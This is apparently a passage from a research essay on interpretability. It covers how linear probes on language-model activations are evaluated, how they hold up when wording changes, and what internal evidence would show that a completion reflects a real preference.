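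The way researchers test a probe can also make it look more accurate than it is. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, first reported that a linear probe was 84.5% accurate at identifying which of two replies a person had preferred. With additional controls, accuracy fell to about 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. That probe predicted people's preferences rather than the model's, but probes for a model's preferences need the same scrutiny when they are tested on pairs.

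### Unfamiliar wording

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether activations are steadier than outputs when the wording changes, though they studied truth instead of preference. They trained probes on the activations of ten models to separate true statements from false ones, then altered the statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order or translation into French and Spanish. They compared these probes with an output-based measure, the probability the model gives to "true" when asked about the statement.

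For Llama 3.1 8B, all the methods separated simple true and false statements almost perfectly with the original wording. All of them got worse as the wording became less familiar to the model. On these statements, the model's output got worse faster than the linear probe on its activations, with a slope of −0.64 compared with −0.43.

Retraining the probes on the altered text didn't prevent the decline. Haller and colleagues therefore attribute it to the model's representations, since retraining would have fixed a probe that was merely fitted to the old wording. Negation was an exception and didn't harm the retrained probes. Larger models were not reliably better, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama declined fastest in one comparison. Directions for preferences may behave differently, but a researcher would have to test them with the same kinds of changes before treating them as a more stable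 measure than completions.

### Internal evidence that would support a completion

Suppose a model completes "The most important thing in life is" with "love". Finding a direction in its activations that raises the probability of "love" would not be further evidence that the model values love, because every word has such a direction. A word's logit is a weighted sum of the final activations, so adding those weights to the activations must raise it.

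More convincing evidence would use labels from another source, such as the advice the model gives when users have to choose between a relationship and something else they value. A researcher could train a linear probe to predict this advice from descriptions of the situations that never mention love. The probe should work on kinds of situation left out of training, predict the advice better than a strong text-embedding model does, and still work when the descriptions are reworded.

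The researcher could then train a copy of the model to give relationships less weight, and run the probe on both versions with identical text. Because the text is identical, a text-embedding model would give both versions the same scores, so a drop in the probe's score could not come from the wording. Finally, the researcher could push the original model's activations along the direction. This should make "love" a more likely completion and also shift the advice, while random pushes of the same size should do neither. That result would connect the completion to something that also affects the model's decisions.

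Failing to find the preference inside the model would be weaker evidence that the completion doesn't reflect one, because the preference might be spread over many directions, as Gemma's choices seem to be, or the researcher might have steered at the wrong layer.
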